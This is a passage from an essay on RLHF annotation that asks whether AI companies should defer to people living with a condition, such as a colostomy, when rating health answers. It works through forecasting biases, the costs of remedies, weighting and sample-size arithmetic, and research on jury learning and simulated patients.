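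An AI judge that reads "people adapt to colostomies better than outsiders expect" might also become more optimistic about depression, where outsiders' forecasts are probably too optimistic already. A specific figure for one condition might affect the judge's forecasts about other conditions less than a general statement would, but that needs testing.

### What it would cost and how to check it

The table gives rough costs, assuming raters earn $20 an hour and read 240 words a minute. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more.

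| Remedy | Added cost per comparison | How it could cause false cheerfulness | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute adaptation exercise | $0.03 if done once per 50 comparisons, $1.67 if done every time | Raters expect everyone to adapt, including people with severe depression | Better forecasts of feelings, followed by different picks |
| Five reports of 60 words each | $0.42 | Contented people are more likely to supply reports | Better forecasts for people whose reports the raters have not read |
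| Two simulated outcomes of 100 words each | $0.28, plus the cost of running the model | The simulator favours happy endings | Simulated outcomes that match follow-up surveys |
| Findings added to an AI judge's instructions | Probably less than a cent | Optimism spreads to conditions the findings don't cover | Better forecasts for the named condition and little change for others |

A remedy should be judged by whether raters' forecasts become more accurate, not by whether their picks become more hopeful. Researchers could test this by asking raters to forecast the well-being of people with several different conditions who have already reported it, then subtracting the reported figure from the forecast. In the dialysis study, for example, the forecast was −0.38 and the reported figure was 0.70, a gap of −1.08. A good remedy would bring that gap close to zero without making forecasts about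 depression more optimistic.

The ranking test that Karimi and colleagues used would provide a further check, because raters couldn't pass it just by becoming more optimistic. If people added ten points to their score for every state of health, the order would stay the same, and so would the eight disagreements with patients' experience. The number of disagreements would fall only if people learned which health problems do more damage to which parts of life. Researchers would still need to measure the gaps between people's scores and patients' scores, since underrating every state equally doesn't change the ranking.

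A company could test whether better forecasts change the training data by giving the remedy to a random half of its raters. Any difference between the two halves should almost disappear when both answers leave the user with a colostomy, as it should in the proposed comparison of affected and outside raters.

### A specimen instruction for the colostomy question

Karimi and colleagues distinguish the consequences of an illness, which are matters of fact, from how much each consequence matters, which is a value judgement. The instruction below is meant to correct the rater's beliefs about the facts and leave the value judgement to the user. It includes both colostomy patients' near-normal moods and the median of 18 months of life that, according to Loewenstein and Ubel, they would give up to be rid of the colostomy. Without the second finding, raters might conclude that a colostomy is no loss.

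> Before you read the answers, write down how satisfied with life, from 0 to 10, you expect this user to be three years after the operation and three years after the other treatment. Then read the five attached reports, which we drew at random from people who have had a permanent colostomy for at least a year, and the findings below. Rely on what these people say rather than on how you imagine you would feel. People with colostomies report moods close to those of other people, but when researchers asked patients to imagine having 120 months to live, half would have given up 18 months or more to be rid of the colostomy. New patients often expect to improve faster than they do. Write down both forecasts again. You don't have to change them. Now compare the answers. Mark an answer down if it tells the user that they will be miserable or that they will soon be fine, but not for calling a colostomy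 a loss or for saying that many people return to work and travel. Check that it explains the risk of the cancer coming back under each treatment. The user decides how much a better chance of survival is worth compared with an intact body, so prefer the answer that helps them decide, even if you would choose differently. After you pick, note what mattered most: the facts, the writing, your forecast of the user's life, or your own values.

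## Giving affected people the decision

However well a company informs its outside raters, they still choose which answer is better. The company could instead give some or all of that choice to people who live, or have lived, with the condition. It would first have to work out what these people can judge better than outside raters. Someone who has had a colostomy for ten years knows what living with one is like, but may know little about how often rectal cancer returns.

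In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three jobs raters might do. They might extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge, or supply evidence about something the designers don't know. They might also exercise authority, as a legislature does, so that their verdict counts because of who they are. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF project, OpenAI openly wanted raters to extend its researchers' preferences, and it used 75% agreement with those researchers as a soft cut-off when choosing raters.

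Coyne holds that raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public, and people with colostomies are not. Their claim to decide rests instead on the evidence they can provide. Coyne cites the philosophical view that people in a given position are often the only ones who can anticipate how a decision will harm them. This view supports deferring to people with colostomies about what life with one is like, and probably about whether an answer sounds pitying, but not about how much a better chance of survival is worth to the user.

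Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and choosing raters to suit each. For the colostomy question, surgeons could check the medical facts, and people with colostomies could judge the forecast and the tone. The user would still weigh the trade-off.

A company can also undo its own efforts by recruiting people with colostomies for what they know, then dropping those who disagree with its model answers. It will keep mainly the ones who think like outsiders. Coyne calls this kind of conflict *self-defeat*. A company might also advertise its deference to outside judges while keeping control, and so look less responsible for harm that is still mostly its fault.

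### From auditing answers to writing the rules

The table runs from the weakest form of deference to the strongest.

| Form | What enters training | Who decides that a question is relevant | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Nothing directly, though engineers may change the data afterwards | Whoever picks the answers to audit, usually the company | The company ignores the findings or never samples the questions that matter |
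| Extra weight | Everyone's picks, with affected people's counting for more | Whoever sets the weights and defines "affected" | The weight is too small to matter, or so large that a handful of people settle everything |
| Routing | Only affected people's picks on the relevant questions | A person or program that sorts the questions | Questions go to the wrong people |
| Writing the rules | Picks by raters or an AI judge following affected people's rules | The rule-writers, if they specify when a rule applies; otherwise the judge | The judge applies a good rule using a bad forecast |

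Affected people can influence the most answers with the least work by writing the principles that an AI judge applies. In a variant of constitutional AI that Coyne describes, an outside body chooses these principles instead of the company. People with colostomies could write a principle such as "say what people with a colostomy give up and what they keep", and the judge could apply it to millions of comparisons. But the judge could still mispredict how a particular user will fare.

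Rules can also go out of date or suit one use but not another. In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, people who stutter helped write the instructions for transcribing stuttered speech. They wanted different standards of accuracy for captions, voice commands and therapy, and the researchers propose that people who stutter lead an ongoing review of the labels. Whether this really defers to them depends on who can overrule the reviewers.

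### How much weight, and how many people

In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, 62% of affected raters picked answer A, which led the user to accept the colostomy, while only 32% of outsiders did. Affected people made up 5% of the pool. For A to get half of the weighted picks, each affected person's pick would have to count *w* times as much as an outsider's, where:

0.05 × *w* × (0.622 − 0.5) = 0.95 × (0.5 − 0.321)

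*w* ≈ 28

If outsiders undervalued the colostomy by 0.15 rather than 0.25, giving affected people a weight of about 10 would be enough. If they undervalued it by 0.05, most outsiders would pick A, so affected people would need no extra weight.

The weights researchers use in practice can be far smaller. In *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise ableism towards autistic people. They had nine annotators, three of whom scored in the clinical range on a questionnaire about autistic traits. Each annotator's weight depended on those traits, their stated acceptance of autistic people, and a reaction-time test of unconscious bias. The weights ranged from 0.88 to 1.17. Using them lowered the models' measured agreement with the annotators in 84% of comparisons, but only by 0.012 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect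 agreement.

With the same weights in the colostomy example, 1.17 for affected people and 0.88 for outsiders, A's share would rise from 33.6% to 34.0%.

Two of the three ingredients in those weights measure attitudes rather than experience. When Rizvi and colleagues weighted by autistic traits alone, the result did not differ significantly from a majority vote. Weighting by attitude may be reasonable for spotting prejudice, but it would be risky for forecasts, because a company that gave more weight to raters who view colostomies positively would be choosing the forecast it wanted.

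A weight of 28 would also make the result less precise. With 1,000 raters, 50 of whom have had a colostomy, the weighted result would be about as precise as one from 140 equally weighted raters, because so much would depend on those 50. Even then, A would only tie. For A to get 60% of the weighted picks, each affected person would have to count about 236 times. The outsiders would then hardly matter, so the company might as well send the question only to affected people.

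It would need surprisingly few of them. To tell a true preference of 62% from an even split, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the preference, the number of judgements is:

[(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.622 × 0.378)) ÷ (0.622 − 0.5)]² ≈ 129

Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at roughly one to ten dollars, so about 130 judgements would cost at most about $1,300, plus recruitment. With only 30 judgements, the company would detect the preference about a quarter of the time. If only 55% of affected people preferred A, the company would need about 780 judgements.

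The judgements must also be independent, but members of a support group may have talked each other into similar views. If the company recruited groups of ten, with the correlation of 0.1 from the earlier example, it would need almost 250 people.

### Predicting what the group would say

Affected people can't rate every pair of answers, so researchers have tried to predict their ratings. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) did this for offensive posts. One part of its system identifies the group a post targets. Another predicts how offensive an annotator would find the post, from 0 to 4, using the annotator's demographic details and answers to a short survey about life online. Together they estimate how members of the targeted group would rate the post.

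The estimates of the group's average rating were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. But in a check of 100 posts, the system identified exactly the right group or groups only 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time.

That matters a good deal for routing. Suppose a sorter sent 58% of the relevant questions to people with colostomies and the rest to outsiders. Over many questions like the one in the example, the better answer would get:

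0.58 × 62.2% + 0.42 × 32.1% = 49.6%

So even after recruiting the right people, the company would have slightly less than a majority for A. A current model could probably sort medical questions better than this older system sorted insults, but some would still be hard. For example, a user might ask about "surgery for a low rectal tumour" without knowing that it could mean a permanent bag.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer choose the group whose judgments are used. The system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer decides who should sit on a jury of, say, twelve, and the system draws annotators who fit, predicts their verdicts, and repeats the draw many times to get a stable result.

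Eighteen moderators of online communities tried it, and the researchers could analyse the choices of 16. The juries those 16 chose reversed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions about which comments were toxic. The reversed decisions tended to involve comments the original annotators had disagreed about.

For the colostomy question, a developer might form a jury of six people with a permanent colostomy and six who had the other treatment, since the user is choosing between those two lives. But a jury can include only people who are in the dataset and whose relevant characteristics it records. The moderators could allot seats by gender, race and political affiliation, but not by disability, which was also missing from the demographic details that Fleisig and colleagues used.

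A developer could also leave a group off the jury on purpose. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest publishing each jury's make-up so people can challenge it. Fleisig and colleagues worry more about honest mistakes, such as failing to recognise which group a comment targets or picking jurors who are likely to agree with the developer.

### What later work found

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on predicting people's ratings from their demographic group in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who had judged things like how polite an email was. When the model had been trained on some of a person's ratings, adding their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions of that person's other ratings, but adding an ID number improved them much more. For people who weren't in the training data, the demographic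 details improved predictions very little. The details had mostly helped with people whose combination of traits was unusual enough to work like an ID.

This might explain part of Fleisig and colleagues' success, because over 90% of the distinct sets of answers in their data were unique to one annotator. It can't explain all of it, since adding an explicit ID didn't help their model. The result also doesn't rule out predicting how people with colostomies would answer questions about colostomies. Orlikowski and colleagues note that a person's background seems to matter most when the text is about people like them, and none of the four details they used is as relevant to those questions as having had the operation.

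Xu, Derricks and colleagues had more success in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* with a model that uses different parts of its network for different demographic groups. The model did especially well on datasets with a lot of disagreement. But *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that models predicted annotators better when the annotators agreed with one another, and finds no significant link between prediction quality and how much data each annotator had supplied. A patient with unusual views may therefore remain hard to predict even after rating hundreds of answers.

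Other researchers give each group its own reward model. One leading method then trains the chatbot to please whichever group is least satisfied. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that this method performs poorly when that group is a minority, as people with colostomies would be. Their alternative, which also learns from what the groups have in common, beat it by up to 20% in head-to-head comparisons.

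*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that narrow groups of this kind supply too little data, while broad ones hide differences among their members. For example, "people who have had a colostomy" would combine those who expected to have it reversed with those who knew it was permanent, and the two groups may have adapted differently.

A method meant to preserve a minority's preferences can weaken their signal. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model for a minority by removing the pairs on which the minority agrees with a general reward model, then giving less weight to the strongest disagreements to avoid an overly biased model. But if the general model has learned a common misprediction about life with a colostomy, the strongest disagreements are where affected people have the most to correct.

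### What health agencies do

Health agencies face a similar choice when they decide whose scores to use in valuing treatments, and most have used the public's. When Helgesson and colleagues published their review in February 2020, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended public preferences, while Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency preferred scores from people who have the condition. Either agency may have revised its guidance since.

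Researchers have shown that experience-based scores are practical on a large scale. Brazier and colleagues describe a Swedish set in which about 45,000 people from the general population valued their own current health. Yet only about 0.1% of them, a few dozen people, had the most severe level of mobility problems. Very ill people may be unable or unwilling to take part, and it is hard to justify asking someone with an incurable illness to imagine a return to full health. An AI company that simply invited all its raters to judge questions about their own health would probably also hear from very few severely ill people.

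Using patients' scores instead of the public's can make some health problems look worse and others milder. In one study that Brazier and colleagues discuss, patients with eight conditions rated their own health. Their scores implied a larger loss from anxiety and depression than the public's scores did, and a smaller loss from pain and limited mobility. An agency that adopted the patients' scores would have more reason to fund treatment for depression.

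Some researchers, including Brazier and colleagues, suggest a compromise in which members of the public learn how people with an illness actually fare before scoring it. Taxpayers would keep their say over spending, but with better forecasts of life with the illness. An AI company would have a practical reason to use informed outsiders, since it may never find 130 people who have lived with a rare condition.

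### When disabled readers preferred the AI's edits

Affected people's judgement can decide which answer is better even if someone else writes the answers. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), 110 disabled people read short stories about characters with disabilities like their own. All the participants had degrees and some training in disability or diversity. They marked phrases they considered ableist, explained why, and rewrote the sentences. The researchers merged the participants' work into one set of edits per story, and GPT-4o produced its own set.

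Just over 100 other disabled people then judged both sets after being told that an AI had written each. On average they agreed with 72.3% of the edits and explanations, with no significant difference between the AI and human sets. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI set, 23.4% preferred the human set, and the rest had no preference. They found the AI set clearer and more consistent, though some thought it was cold or removed mentions of disability too readily. They valued the human set for its grounding in experience but complained that it was wordy and that its edits didn't always match the explanations.

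The comparison put the human edits at a disadvantage. They merged several people's writing, which rarely produces the best prose. They also weren't purely human, because GPT-4o drafted the summaries that the researchers then edited back towards the participants' own words. The AI had written the stories, too. The study gives good evidence that disabled readers can like an AI's edits, but it doesn't show that the AI understands ableism better than disabled people do, and it didn't test who makes better forecasts.

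It does suggest a sensible division of labour, in which a model drafts the answers and affected people judge them.

### Objections to deference

Affected people often disagree with one another. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, agreement about which sentences were ableist ranged from 0.18 to 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and DisaBench found similarly low agreement. This is less of a problem for forecasts, because a company needs only a reliable average, not one correct answer from each person. People who disagree about which phrases are insulting may also still give similar accounts of their daily lives. In the worked example, 38% of affected raters pick B, and a reward model can learn that split if engineers keep the individual picks.

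Small panels make disagreement hard to interpret. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that when three annotators split two to one, the dissenter may have different values or may have misread the post.

More worryingly, the affected people who take part may not be typical. Those who are doing well, write fluently and have time to spare are easier to recruit. Suppose that accepting the colostomy is really worth 0.65 to the average patient and refusing it is worth 0.70, but the contented patients who volunteer value accepting it at 0.80. They would pick A 62% of the time, although this time A would be the wrong choice for the average patient.

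Ratings of the other treatment are also missing some patients. Those who kept their anus and died when the cancer returned can't rate it, so it looks safer than it was. A company could reduce both errors by recruiting patients before treatment, following all of them and recording any deaths. That would take years, so the company would probably have to use data from hospitals.

Some people can't respond, including many with advanced dementia. Carers could answer for them, but carers have their own interests. If a user asks whether their mother should move into a care home, a carer who rates the answers may be thinking partly of their own exhaustion. That is a legitimate concern that a good answer might address, but it isn't evidence of how the mother would feel. A company could ask raters to judge the carer's needs and the mother's likely feelings separately. Where possible, it should also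 use what the person said earlier in the illness and how they seem from day to day.

Deferring to affected people also means asking them to reveal private information. Survey answers can sometimes replace more private details. Fleisig and colleagues found that race, social media use and whether someone considers toxic posts a problem predicted ratings about as well as a full demographic profile. But those answers wouldn't identify people who have a colostomy. Fleisig and colleagues also warn that detailed records can make annotators identifiable. A patient organisation could confirm that someone has the condition and pass on their choices without their name. This check would also discourage people from falsely claiming a condition to get the work.

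The work can be unpleasant and poorly rewarded. *AUTALIC* (2024), the dataset of sentences that Rizvi and colleagues used, relied on nine student volunteers, at least three of them neurodivergent. The volunteers read hostile language about autistic people in return for research experience, mentoring and authorship. That may be a fair exchange for a student who cares about the subject, but a company that needs thousands of judgements should pay for them. Smith and colleagues paid $4.50 for a task that took about 18 minutes, or $15 an hour, and gave bonuses to people who needed longer.

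Finally, affected people can mispredict life *without* their condition, as dialysis patients did when they overestimated how happy they would be with healthy kidneys. This matters for the colostomy question because answer B leads to a life without one. If people with colostomies knew that accepting was worth 0.80 but overvalued refusing by 0.15, their chance of picking A would be:

σ(5 × [0.80 − 0.85]) = σ(−0.25) = 43.8%

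Most of them would then pick the worse answer, despite knowing what a colostomy is like. This is a strong reason not to ask one group of patients to choose between the two lives. Instead, people with colostomies and people who had the other treatment could each report on their own lives. Someone would still have to combine the reports, so affected people would supply the forecasts but not make the final choice.

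The earlier worry that people adapt by lowering their hopes also applies here, but it is more about what counts as a good life than about who should predict whether a life will be good.

### Whether simulated patients can stand in

A company that struggles to find real patients might ask a language model to play them. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they had generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient chose between pairs of treatments that differed in things like expected survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the next 20 with 70.5% accuracy, about the same as relatives achieve in studies of treatment decisions.

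That result depended on having the patient's earlier answers. In a separate test, accuracy was 53% with five sample answers, barely better than guessing, and rose to 64% with ten before levelling off. So the method could extrapolate from what a real patient has already said, but it couldn't replace asking them. The synthetic patients may also have been more predictable than real ones. As with relatives, these figures measure how well the method predicts a choice, not how well it predicts the way the person will feel afterwards.

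Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, only a description of a person, such as their age, sex and education. The models then read hospital discharge notes and answered questions about them as that person. Their answers resembled people's more closely on factual questions than on how clear or difficult the notes seemed. They also chose "I don't know" less often than people did. Simulated patients who understate uncertainty would be a poor guide to decisions that many real patients are unsure about.

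The researchers recruited the 99 people in the comparison as members of the public, not as patients, and asked them to imagine being patients. That may not matter much for understanding a discharge note, but a model that matched such people perfectly in predicting life with a colostomy would reproduce the outsiders' error.

Adding more simulated patients wouldn't help, because they would all share the model's errors. Simulated patients could still help test whether a question is confusing before real patients see it. Before using them for anything more, a company should compare their predictions with real patients' reports separately for each condition, using only patients whose answers the model was never given.
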